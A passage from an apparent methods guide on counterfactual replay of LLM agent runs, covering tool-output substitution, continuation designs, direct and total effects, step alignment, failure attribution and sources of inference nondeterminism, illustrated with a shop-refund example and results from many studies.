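The model may have depended on the payment identifier even though the count for it was zero. Xu and colleagues recorded which tool the model favoured but not the arguments it would pass, so the count would still be zero if a false identifier led the model to send a refund to the wrong account. In 31 of the 37 tasks, the true identifier had also appeared earlier in the prefix, so the model had another source for it.

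The experiment covers one model, one kind of task and one type of call, and its three results come from different numbers of tasks. Because the later actions came from the benchmark's reference solution, the experiment can't show what the agent would have done by itself.

### Changing the reply or the data behind it

Xu and colleagues changed only the text that the model read. The database and all the other tools still returned the true values. In the refund run, a text-only change like this would show "2 days" at the third call, but an agent that opened the shipping record again would find "8 days". A state-level change avoids this mismatch. The experimenter edits the delivery date in the shop's database just before the third call, so the tool itself returns "2 days" and every later read returns the same date.

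A text-only change tests whether an action depends on that one reply, while a state-level change tests whether it depends on the fact, however many times the agent looks it up. If an agent always reads a record twice before paying, a text-only change to the first read might have no effect because the second read returns the original value, while a state-level change might have a large effect.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) shows that a second attempt can improve an agent's accuracy after a tool returns an altered result. Agents answered questions about small data tables while software between the agent and its tools altered some results but left the tables intact. When the software altered only the first eligible result, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89 percent of 118 tasks correctly. When it was given a second attempt, which could read unaltered results, it answered all of them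 correctly, even without an instruction to check anything.

Tao and Yin tested this more directly on 24 tasks drawn from public data. On each task, the agent started again twice and twice reviewed a saved transcript that contained the false result. With clean evidence available, 48 of 48 restarts and 47 of 48 reviews gave the correct answer. When the software falsified the later evidence too, no restart or review did. An experimenter who finds no effect from a text-only change should therefore check whether the agent read the true value later in the continuation.

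A middle course is to intercept every later read of the shipping record and return "2 days" each time. This works only if the experimenter knows every place where the agent could find the delay, such as the order page, the courier's messages or the results of a direct database query.

State-level changes have the same weakness if the data exist in several copies. Zhang and Li had to edit their biological measurements in every layer of each file, including the raw counts. The files also came with precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. During development, one agent read an old file name in the header of a compressed file and discovered from it that two genes had been swapped.

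Editing the database can also contradict what the agent has already read. If the first call returned an order record with the delivery date, the edited date will conflict with the one in the agent's prefix. The experimenter could avoid this by making the change before the first call, but the replay would no longer test the third call on its own. Any effect of editing the database also includes the effect of later reads, so it should be attributed to the fact rather than to one particular output.

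The choice matters most when the output reports something the agent has just done. At the fourth call of the refund run, the payment system confirms the $20 refund. If the experimenter replaces the confirmation with a failure message even though the simulated payment has gone through, a sensible agent may pay the refund again.

Pakhomov and colleagues tested this situation on 65 AppWorld tasks. They stopped each run just after the agent had written something to a database. They then varied two things separately: whether the reply reported success or failure, and whether the database contained the change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there, with these average success rates:

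| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% |

The same success message lowered the success rate by 17 points in one world and raised it by 10 in the other. False failure messages also led to duplicates. In the 40 tasks where the original action had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51 percent of continuations after a false failure message, compared with 4 percent after a true success message. The wording may explain part of this difference, because the failure message stated that no data had changed and the success message had no matching statement.

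Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that editing only the text measures the influence of what the agent is shown, given the world as it stands. Measuring the total effect requires changing the text and the world together. A text-only edit can also create a combination of text and world that would never arise in an ordinary run.

For an output that the agent only reads, changing just the text is a more precise test and easier to do. If the continuations show that the agent looked the fact up again, the experimenter can repeat the test with the database changed too. For an output that confirms an action, it is safer to change the text and the database together, unless the aim is to study false confirmations.

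### Making the new value believable

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which tests whether summaries leave out facts from their sources, requires a replacement to change the meaning and not only the wording, keep the same type and form, and remain grammatical and plausible in context. If the original is a duration longer than a week, "2 days" meets all three conditions. "Over a week" fails the first because it is still true, and "early June" fails the second because it is a date.

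The fields must also make sense together. If the shipping record gives a promised date of 1 June and a delivery date of 9 June, changing the delay to "2 days" creates an obvious error, even though each field is valid on its own, so the delivery date must also change to 3 June. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026), which edits medical case records, allows several edits for one change when the record repeats a fact or contains a statement that would conflict with the new one.

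To measure whether a change looks odd, Xu and colleagues calculated how improbable each reply was under the model, first given only the tool's description and then given the whole prefix. Given only the description, the error message was less probable than the original record in all 53 tasks. The false statuses were less probable in 25 of 46 and the false payment identifiers in 18 of 37, which is about half, so the form of these replies didn't distinguish them from the originals. Adding the prefix did make the false identifier stand out in 30 of the 31 tasks where the true one had appeared earlier. An experimenter could screen changes this way before running anything, if the model's token probabilities are available.

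The size of the change also matters. A change to "7 days" is too small to affect the refund, while a delay of "400 days" may prompt the agent to investigate the record instead of applying the policy. Impossible values are worse. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in factual claims, asked language models to verify the claims, and found that many models dismissed negative numbers as typing errors.

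The kind of falsehood affects how often agents check it. Averaged over nine combinations of model and agent software, Tao and Yin's agents looked for further evidence in 67 percent of runs after receiving an outdated description of the data, but in only 21 percent after receiving a total that the software had multiplied by some factor. Under a text-only change, a later read is therefore much more likely to correct an outdated description than a multiplied total.

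Before running the agent, it helps to check that the change alters the correct answer. Tao and Yin did this with fixed tool calls and no model, and found that the false result clearly changed the conclusion in 119 of 131 tasks. In the other 12, an agent could have used the false result and still given the original answer. For the refund run, this check means applying the policy by hand to a delay of 2 days.

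A single false value may also have effects that other false values wouldn't, so COVERAGE-TRACE averages the effect over several valid alternatives. When a decision depends on a threshold, it is better to look at each value separately. Suppose an agent never gives a refund when the delay is 2 or 4 days and always gives one when it is 6 or 12. The average refund rate over the four values is 50 percent, which hides the switch between 4 and 6 days. That switch suggests the agent is probably applying the 5-day limit, which a single test at 2 days can't establish.

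### Whether the agent notices the change

An agent that suspects tampering may behave differently because of the suspicion. There is little direct evidence about this for tool outputs, and most of the research concerns edits to a model's own earlier words.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted passages into models' earlier messages or reasoning that argued against the models' usual preferences. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these passages as foreign, depending on where they were inserted, and never disowned text it had written itself. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning anything was wrong. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that models, when asked, detected edits to their reasoning with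 only very modest accuracy.

These rates may not apply to a shipping record, because the model didn't write it and can't compare it with its own style. Accidental traces of the editing are more likely to reveal the change. In one of the tests by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, the software had added hidden formatting tags when it reloaded old messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed the results substantially.

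The remedy is to process the changed and unchanged runs in the same way. After the incident with the compressed file, Zhang and Li passed every file, edited or not, through the same program before an agent saw it. In a replay, the software that inserts "2 days" in the changed runs should also insert the original "8 days" in the unchanged runs, so that both contain any trace it leaves.

The experimenter should also search the continuations for remarks about inconsistent or suspicious data, and can ask the agent about them after it finishes, so the question can't affect its actions. Neither check is conclusive. A model may react to a change without mentioning it, and Zhang and Li's agents often noticed a change but kept their original answer. Runs with such remarks are best reported separately and also kept in the main count. Dropping them would leave only the runs in which the agent accepted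 the record without comment, which may overstate how readily it acts on the record's contents.

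## Continuing the run when it takes a different path

Once the shipping record shows "2 days", an agent that applies the shop's policy won't pay the $20, so its next action differs from the recorded one. A continuation whose actions differ from the recorded ones is called a branch.

An altered run can diverge quickly from the recorded one. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test that removed a web agent's first chosen action, forcing it to start with a different one. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28.1 percent of pairs, and the two pages it had reached shared about half of their combined vocabulary. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Either way, a step-by-step comparison soon pairs unrelated actions. The experimenter therefore has to decide how much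 of the recorded run to keep, what to return when the agent makes an unrecorded call, and which actions to compare.

### Three ways to continue

The design that needs the least computation measures only the next decision. The experimenter puts "2 days" in the prefix, samples the agent's fourth action many times and stops there. Each sample takes one model response and needs no working tools. This tests whether the refund depended on the tool output, but not whether the e-mail did.

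A second design keeps the recorded history that follows the changed output. To test the e-mail, the experimenter takes the recorded prefix for the fifth action, changes "8 days" to "2 days", leaves the $20 refund and its confirmation unchanged, and lets the model choose the next action. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how agents find the right tool, calls a similar design teacher forcing. Its software records each tool the agent selects but puts the benchmark's correct call into the context, so that one wrong selection can't affect the next. Xu and colleagues also kept a fixed history in their retail experiment.

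In the third design, the agent runs freely. Its own actions go into the context, the tools respond to them, and any consequences affect later steps. *Project Ariadne* (2026) uses this design to test whether an agent's answer follows from its stated reasoning. It changes one reasoning step and has the agent regenerate all the later ones.

| Design | What the agent has in front of it before the e-mail | Likely e-mail |
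|---|---|---|
| Next decision only | The test stops before this point | None |
| Recorded history kept | "2 days", a $20 refund and a confirmation | Announces a $20 refund |
| Free run | "2 days" and no refund | Explains that no refund is due |

The designs give the same result for the refund because that decision comes immediately after the shipping record. Their results can differ from the second action after the record onward. A free run therefore also provides the next-decision result if the experimenter saves the first action of each continuation.

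### Direct and total effects

The e-mail results differ because the shipping record can affect the e-mail directly or by way of the refund.

Let E be "the e-mail announces a $20 refund", and let M stand for everything between the changed output and the e-mail, which here is the refund and its confirmation. The total effect lets M respond to the change. The direct effect holds M at its recorded value, m:

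Total effect = P(E | o₃) − P(E | o₃′)

Direct effect = P(E | o₃, M = m) − P(E | o₃′, M = m)

Free runs estimate the total effect, while runs that keep the recorded history estimate only the direct effect. Suppose the e-mail always matches the refund decision in free runs, so the total effect on the e-mail is 0.90, the same as for the refund. Suppose also that when the recorded refund is kept in place, all 20 e-mails announce it under "8 days" and 18 of 20 do under "2 days". The direct effect is then only 0.10, so the record affects the e-mail mostly through the refund decision.

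Keeping the later tool results after deleting an earlier one can hide how much the agent depended on the earlier one. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe a run in which a search agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It put her name in its next query, which returned the party. If an experimenter deletes the first passage and lets the agent run freely from there, the agent doesn't learn whose party to look up. But the answer will probably stay the same if the experimenter keeps the later results, because they still include the party.

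Most questions about responsibility are about the total effect, which describes what the agent would have done if the tool had returned something else. The direct effect is useful for narrower questions, such as whether an agent checks the record again before it writes to a customer.

Subtracting the direct effect from the total doesn't always give the share that passed through other actions. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, warns against reporting the remainder as a share when the two routes work in opposite directions. For example, a retrieved document may support approving a loan and also prompt a later check that raises a flag. In one of Mahale's constructed cases, the total effect was 0.30 and the direct effect was −0.10. The remainder was 0.40, which can't be a share of the total because it is 133 percent of it.

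### What can go wrong with each design

A kept history may describe events that the agent would rarely bring about. For example, the kept history may include a $20 refund even though the agent pays the customer in only 1 of 20 free continuations after reading "2 days". Mahale measured this problem in a constructed model where a tool call copies the value of an earlier retrieval 90 percent of the time. The agent would have made the recorded tool call 89.9 percent of the time with the original retrieval and 9.7 percent of the time with a changed one. Mahale recommends reporting the two figures separately because their average is close to 50 percent however reliably the tool call copies the retrieval.

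The recorded history can also contain other copies of the original value. The agent may have written "the parcel was 8 days late" in its reasoning before the refund, or typed it into the payment form as the reason. If the experimenter changes only the shipping record, those copies stay in the prefix, and a direct effect of zero may mean only that the agent read the old figure from one of them. Removing the copies helps, but each removal changes the history further.

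A free run avoids both problems because the agent writes everything after the change itself. In exchange, its total effect includes every reaction to the change, such as retries and runs that never finish. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested models that answer questions about a picture by zooming in on parts of it. For a next-decision test, they replaced one zoomed-in crop with a crop from elsewhere in the picture and made the model choose an answer at once. They measured how far the probability of the correct answer exceeded that of the strongest wrong one, and took the difference between the real and false crops. For a free-run test, they replaced every crop and let the model continue. These are the results for three models on V*, a test of fine visual detail:

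| Model | Average effect of one crop on the immediate answer | Change in accuracy in the free run | Free runs that reached the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.053 | +0.5 points | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 0.063 | −64.2 points | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.198 | −60.7 points | 59.2% |

DeepEyes and Mini-o3 look similar in the next-decision test but very different in the free run. Mini-o3 and the Qwen model often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept making new crop calls until they reached the limit. When Wang, Peng and colleagues made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered only partly, so unfinished runs explain only some of the drop. The free run falsified every crop, while the next-decision test falsified only one, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the test design.

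Combining the measures into one score hides differences like these. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues add up a document's effects on the quality of the next query, the quality of the final answer and the number of turns. A document that improved only the next query can get the same total as one that improved only the answer.

In a free run, the rules for continuing must also be identical with and without the change. *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule when training groups of cooperating models. The method freezes the context at one message, tries alternative messages in its place, and continues from each one with the same frozen copy of the models. The equivalent for a tool output is to use the same model version, sampling settings, tools and step limit in the changed and unchanged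 runs.

### When the agent makes a call that nobody recorded

Suppose the agent reads "2 days", finds that this conflicts with the customer's complaint, and opens the courier's tracking page. The recorded agent never opened that page, so the log contains no reply to this request. The experimenter has four options.

**Running the call in the restored environment** is the best option where it's available. In OpsWorld, the simulated shop that Canale and Soulis built, the agent can make any call. The main bias comes from changing only the text of the tool output, because the tracking page still shows 8 days and pushes the agent back toward the recorded refund. If a live service has changed since the recording, replays with the original output don't correct for that when only the runs with the changed output open the page.

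**One option is to return the result of a similar recorded call.** Shadow has a setting that does this, using the nearest recorded call to the same tool. It compares the names of the arguments and not their values, so a request for one customer's order could return another customer's. Matching on values would still rely on an assumption that *TAPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, calls parameter determinism: two calls with nearly the same arguments are requests for the same information, whatever happened earlier in the run. That is reasonable for a search of a fixed encyclopedia but fails for an order page, which changes once the agent has issued a refund. Because every result comes from the recorded run, this option tends to push the new run back toward the recorded one and hide how later actions depended on the changed output.

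A placeholder reply keeps the run going, but the agent may react to the missing information as it would to a deleted output. A language model can simulate a more natural reply, though it has to make up the facts, which will probably be ordinary ones that fit the run so far. If the simulated tracking page shows a 2-day delay, the agent won't issue the refund, partly because of that made-up detail.

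In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replace a step in a failed run and test whether the run would then succeed. They execute the result for programming tasks, but for mathematics, web questions and medical browsing they have a model predict the outcome. Of the 555 repairs they count as successful, 354 come from those three groups, so much of their evidence depends on how well the model predicts, as well as on the agent.

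Shadow can also halt with an error at the first unrecorded call and mark the run as having branched there. This avoids inventing a tool output, but the halted runs are often the ones that the change affected most. Suppose that unchanged replays pay a $20 refund 95 percent of the time. Of 20 changed continuations, 15 open the tracking page and halt, while the other 5 pay the refund immediately. If the experimenter discards the halted runs, the refund rate is 100 percent, and the record seems to have no effect. It's better to calculate the two extremes. The rate is 100 percent if all 15 halted runs would have paid, and 25 percent if none would have. The effect, measured as the drop from the unchanged rate, could therefore be anything from −0.05 to 0.70, so the test doesn't settle whether the refund depended on the record.

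The unrecorded call is sound evidence under all four options, because the agent chose it before receiving any substitute reply. If agents open the tracking page in 15 of 20 changed runs and in no unchanged ones, that lookup depends on the shipping record. Only the actions after the call are affected by the bias. A report should give the number of changed and unchanged runs that received a substitute reply, and the step where each run first received one.

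A step limit creates the same problem as a halt. Shadow stops after 32 turns unless the user chooses another limit. If a run stops before the e-mail, we can't tell whether the agent would have sent one, so counting the run as "no e-mail" could make the changed tool output seem to have an effect it didn't have.

### Matching the steps of two runs

Suppose that the changed record says "12 days". The policy still pays $20, but the agent checks the tracking page first. It then issues the same refund and sends the same e-mail as in the recorded run. A comparison by position gives this result:

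| Position | Recorded run | Continuation | Verdict by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Refund $20 | Open tracking page | Changed |
| 5 | Send e-mail | Refund $20 | Changed |
| 6 | (run has ended) | Send e-mail | New |

All three verdicts are misleading. The refund and the e-mail are the same as before, and only the lookup is new. In a run of 66 steps, one extra call near the start could produce dozens of false changes like these.

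Matching calls by tool and arguments solves this case. *AgentLTL* (2026), which checks whether agents follow required procedures, aligns two lists of calls by finding the way to turn one into the other with the lowest total penalty. An exact match adds 0, the same tool with different arguments adds 0.5, and a different tool, an added call or a missing call adds 1. The best alignment here pairs the two refunds and the two e-mails and leaves the lookup unpaired, for a total of 1. Matching by position gives a total of 3, from two changed tools and an added call.

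That method keeps the calls in order. *M^3-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that work with text and images, instead pairs calls that have similar tools and arguments, wherever they occur. This suits calls that an agent can make in any order, such as opening the order record and the policy page. It's less suitable when order matters, because it would pair a refund issued before the agent read the policy with one issued afterward.

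Matching actions by their arguments can be too strict, since two search queries with the same purpose may share few words. The object an action targets is often more stable. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reduces each step of a coding run to a type of action and a target, such as reading a particular file, then aligns the runs and marks the stretches that remain unmatched or out of order. In one of its examples, two agents fixed the same bug in 10 and 49 steps, so matching by position would not have worked. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate graphical interfaces, also includes the state before and after each action, so the same click on a materially different screen counts as a different action.

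For the refund run, it makes sense to match by object first and then compare content. The e-mail announcing a refund and the one refusing it both go to the same customer about the same complaint, so matching by object pairs them, and comparing their text shows the change.

Comparing final states avoids having to align the steps of two runs, so runs of very different lengths can still be compared. The scoring program that Canale and Soulis use compares the refunds for each order to the cent, cancellations, the net movement of stock and the required e-mails. But a lookup doesn't change the final state, and errors can cancel out, as when an agent removes ten items from stock and later puts them back.

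There can be more than one best way to align two runs, especially when an agent repeats the same call. In *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026) took pairs of coding and database runs that differed by at least one edit and aligned each pair in two ways that were equally good by the chosen measure. In 55.9 percent of the 1,586 pairs, the two alignments placed the differences at different points in the run. The problem was worst for agents whose logs contained mostly one kind of action. The study also compared a single M^3-Bench run with itself and found 32 equally good matchings. The score for keeping calls in the right order ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which matching was used.

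An experimenter can avoid most alignment problems by deciding before any run which events to count, such as "the agent refunds this order" or "the agent tells the customer that no refund is due". Counting these events anywhere after the change requires no alignment. Alignment is still useful for finding differences that nobody anticipated, provided the conclusion holds under every equally good matching.

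### Actions that vanish or appear

After the change to "2 days", the agent usually issues no refund, so there is no amount to compare with the original $20. Only 1 of the 20 continuations issued one. Averaging only the refunds that still happen would base the result on that single run, and might suggest that the amount hadn't changed. It's better to keep all 20 runs in the count and record "no refund" as an outcome, or as $0 if the measure is an amount.

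A new action in the changed runs may not be a result of the change. If the agent refers the complaint to a supervisor in 12 of 20 changed runs but not in the recorded run, the experimenter should also count referrals in the unchanged replays. The agent may sometimes refer the complaint when it reads "8 days", even if it didn't in the recorded run.

Some comparison methods check for differences in only one direction. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills*, compared coding runs with and without an added instruction document. Their software aligns the two runs, then makes an extra pass to find files that the agent wrote only when it had the document. This catches additions that the alignment would miss, but a dependence test also needs a pass for file writes that disappeared.

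Scores based on the recorded actions can miss extra actions. Zhang and colleagues found this fault in Earth-Agent, a benchmark that divides the number of matching calls at the start of a run by the length of the reference run. A run that completes the reference and then does something extra gets full marks, as happened in 218 of the 1,532 runs they checked. Dividing by the length of the longer run corrects this. In the refund example, the uncorrected score would give full marks to an agent that issued the $20 refund, sent the e-mail and then refunded the customer again.

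### Why early steps can look influential

When an agent runs freely from an early step, it makes every later random decision again. Shah identified the confusion this causes when one resamples the agent's own decisions to find which of them made a run fail.

Suppose the agent always opens the same three pages but mistakenly refunds $40 in 30 percent of runs, including the recorded one. If the experimenter redraws the first action, the agent opens the order record as before, but it later makes the refund decision again and gets it right 70 percent of the time. Redrawing the first action therefore seems to rescue 70 percent of runs, even though that action played no part in the mistake. Redrawing the second action, the third action or the refund decision itself gives the same 70 percent. Redrawing the e-mail rescues no runs, because the agent sends it after the mistake.

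Mahale proved that in some runs the size of the effect cannot distinguish a relevant step from an irrelevant one. The proof uses a model with four steps, each with a value of 0 or 1. The first and third are coin flips that affect nothing. The second is a retrieval, also a coin flip, and the fourth is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and the tool call. In the recorded run both are 1, so the outcome is 1.

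| Redrawn step | Effect if later decisions are redrawn too | Effect if later randomness stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3. No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redrawing the first step leads to a new retrieval, which averages 0.50, and the tool call then averages 0.50 too. The expected outcome falls from 1 to 0.50, the same as when the experimenter redraws the retrieval itself. Redrawing the third step keeps the retrieval at 1 but redraws the tool call, so the expected outcome is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95, the same as when the experimenter redraws the tool call itself.

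### The point-of-commitment rule and its limits

Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, attributes the failure to the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. After that step, choosing again no longer rescues the run. In the refund example, the rule correctly selects the refund decision.

The rule finds where the outcome became fixed, which may not be where it originated. Mahale applied it to 60 random runs of the four-step model, and it selected the tool call every time. When the later randomness was kept the same, the step with the largest effect was the retrieval in 52 of the 60 runs. Mahale doesn't count the rule's choice as an error, since the tool call did finalize the outcome, although the value it copied came from the retrieval. An investigator has to say whether the result identifies the step that fixed the outcome or the step where it originated.

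The rule's result also depends on the number of continuations. With only 20 runs, the interval for a late step with a small effect, such as the −0.05 in Mahale's model, may include zero, and the rule will then select an earlier step. Because the rule selects only one step, it can't divide responsibility when a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Shah handles that case with a separate method that averages each step's contribution over many combinations of redrawn and retained steps.

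Redrawing a step can't reveal its effect if the agent takes that step the same way every time. When Mahale made the tool call always copy the retrieval, redrawing the call never changed its value, so its measured effect was exactly zero. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original.

Keeping the later randomness the same, as in the table's last column, removes the confusion without the rule, but it can miss a direct effect. In about one run in ten, the tool call in Mahale's model reverses the retrieval's value instead of copying it. The two values then always average one half, and the retrieval's total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. The method is also difficult to use with language models, because the same random draw can select different words once the texts differ. Mahale works out how to share draws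 as efficiently as possible, but tests this only on artificial word probabilities.

### Why a substitution rarely needs the rule

An experimenter who substitutes a tool output can make the same error by comparing the changed continuations with only the single recorded run. Suppose the recorded run is one of the 30 percent in which the agent mistakenly refunds $40, and the experimenter changes an irrelevant detail in the order record, such as the color of the wrapping. About 70 percent of the continuations will then refund the correct amount, and the color will seem to have caused the mistake.

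Comparing against unchanged replays from the same step removes this bias. The agent makes every later decision afresh in those replays too, so it will also refund the correct amount in about 70 percent of them, and the expected difference is zero. Canale and Soulis subtract this kind of control from their scores, and it also accounts for any effect of restarting the run. Chance variation between the two finite sets of runs remains.

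The changed and unchanged replays have to restart from the same point. If the unchanged replays start at the first call, they may open different pages before they reach the shipping record, while the changed replays all keep the first two recorded calls. The difference between the two sets would then include the effect of those earlier choices. Testing outputs at several steps therefore requires a set of unchanged replays for each step.

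With that control, a large effect from changing an early output is real. Changing the price in the order record may alter the refund, the e-mail and any later correction, because they all follow from it. The point-of-commitment rule would reject this result and pick a later step, so it's unsuitable for finding what an action depended on. The rule is useful for finding which of the agent's own decisions settled the outcome, since redrawing a decision changes nothing else and so leaves no altered version to compare with an unchanged one.

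## Separating the effect of the change from ordinary variation

If the agent no longer issues the refund after the shipping record changes to "2 days", the new figure may be the reason, or the agent's actions may just have varied between runs. To separate the two, the experimenter has to measure how much the agent's actions vary when every tool output stays the same.

### Why identical input can lead to different actions

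The most familiar cause of ordinary variation between replays is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The serving software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An agent with a 90 percent chance of choosing the refund tool will do something else in about one replay in ten.

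The text can vary between runs even at a temperature of zero, when the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open model, answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

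The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model gives the same result every time if the server processes exactly the same set of requests. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers used to give, that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order.

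A server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. The server's kernels, the small programs that run on the chip, split up their sums according to that size, so the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one is chosen, and all the later text depends on that choice.

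Restoring a run adds another source of variation, because the server processes the whole prefix together, whereas the model originally generated its own words one token at a time. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on identical text in vLLM, a widely used serving program. With vLLM's standard settings and the model Llama 3.1 8B, the raw scores for the next token matched exactly in only 53 of 384 comparisons. Most such mismatches are probably too small to change a word, but they can still make a replay depart from the recording, even on a machine with no other users.

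*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of GPUs can also alter a model's responses, and that in reasoning models a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning.

Companies also update hosted models. In a 2023 guide, OpenAI said that each reply carried a fingerprint identifying the model and the equipment that served it, and that the fingerprint might change a few times a year. OpenAI promised only that outputs would "mostly" be identical, even when the fingerprint, settings and random seed were the same. Microsoft gives a similar warning in its documentation.

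Finally, the tools may behave differently during the replay. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Wikipedia's servers answered a request normally the first time but returned a "too many requests" error the second time.

### What temperature zero fixes

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but not the other causes of variation. It also changes what the test measures. Suppose that changing the delay from "8 days" to "7 days" lowers an agent's chance of paying from 60 to 55 percent, and that the choice depends on one token. At temperature zero the agent pays in both cases, so the change seems to have no effect. If the chance had fallen from 51 to 49 percent, the agent would have gone from always paying to never paying. The test should therefore use the same temperature the agent runs at in ordinary use.

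If the server and the tools are fully deterministic, ten replays at temperature zero are ten copies of one run. Ten refunds in one condition and none in the other would then show that this one path changed, but the 20 runs would not be a sample of the agent's behaviour, so a significance test on them would be meaningless. A deterministic server is more useful with a normal temperature and a different seed for each replay.

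Some services no longer let users control random sampling. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model ignores the temperature setting without returning an error, so a script that sets it to zero will still sample. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, says that the company has deprecated the seed setting in one of its interfaces and left it out of the newer one.

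### The cost of deterministic serving

Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can remove the variation that comes from batches, usually by replacing the kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, Thinking Machines Lab got the same text about Feynman all 1,000 times. vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one in SGLang, another serving program.

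A fixed order is slower because it rules out optimizations that the standard kernels use. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found a larger slowdown with a bigger model. Their 300 requests, modelled on real traffic, took 124 seconds in vLLM's batch-invariant mode and 37 seconds in its standard mode. The slowdown can also affect other users of the same server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch of 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slow kernels and throughput fell by 56 percent.

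Both papers offer methods with less overhead. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, periodically checks it against a deterministic calculation and discards whatever fails the check. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but pad each batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so the order of addition stays the same. Their method had 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than batch-invariant kernels. It works best when many requests run together, which suits a test with hundreds of continuations. With a single active request and a batch size above 64, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode.

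A deterministic mode may not work for the model that the agent uses. In tests by Qin and colleagues, results from vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. With Gemma 3 4B, vLLM's and SGLang's modes both failed some comparisons of every kind. When the server split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes, results from vLLM's mode matched in none of 90 comparisons. vLLM's documentation for the mode, *Batch Invariance*, still describes it as a beta version and doesn't include Gemma 3 in its list of models the developers have tested. Results from Vosti, which Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Vosti runs on a single graphics chip, and neither it nor the method of Zhao and colleagues guarantees the same result on different hardware.

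An ordinary dependence test doesn't need any of this. It can let the agent vary, provided the experimenter measures the variation.

### The unchanged replay as the control

Unchanged replays provide that measurement. The estimate is the action's rate under the changed output minus its rate in unchanged replays from the same step. Suppose the agent refunds $20 in 9 of 10 unchanged replays and in 1 of 10 replays with "2 days":

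1/10 − 9/10 = −0.80

The change lowered the refund rate by 80 percentage points. The effect of the original output, defined earlier as the refund rate with the original output minus the rate with the changed output, is therefore 0.80.

The recorded run is no substitute for these replays. Luan and colleagues tested this with SymTrace, their software for recording teams of agents and replaying them from a log. They took 54 successful runs on difficult web tasks, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature zero, and ran each task again three times from the start with the same settings. Of these 162 attempts, 85 failed.

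Failures were more stable. Up to three unguided reruns repaired only 6.90 percent of 536 failed runs. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 4.29 percent, and having a second agent criticize it repaired 3.73 percent. Neither method did better than trying again, but without the reruns as a control, both would have seemed to help a little.

Restoring the recorded steps reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. Reruns from the start reproduced the original failure 67.97 percent of the time, and SymTrace's replays reproduced it 80.78 percent of the time. The advantage was 9.80 percentage points when the replay kept two or three recorded steps and 25.69 points when it kept nine or more. Some of the remaining variation is measurement error, because another model judged whether each failure was the same as the original. The researchers checked 72 of its verdicts and confirmed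 five mistakes, all of them genuine reproductions that the model had missed. A model that decides whether an e-mail "announces a refund" could add variation in the same way.

Timing can also bias the comparison. If all the unchanged replays run at night and all the changed ones run the next afternoon, a busier server, a model update or a rate limit could explain the difference. Running both kinds in random order prevents this. Saving any fingerprint the service returns helps detect model updates.

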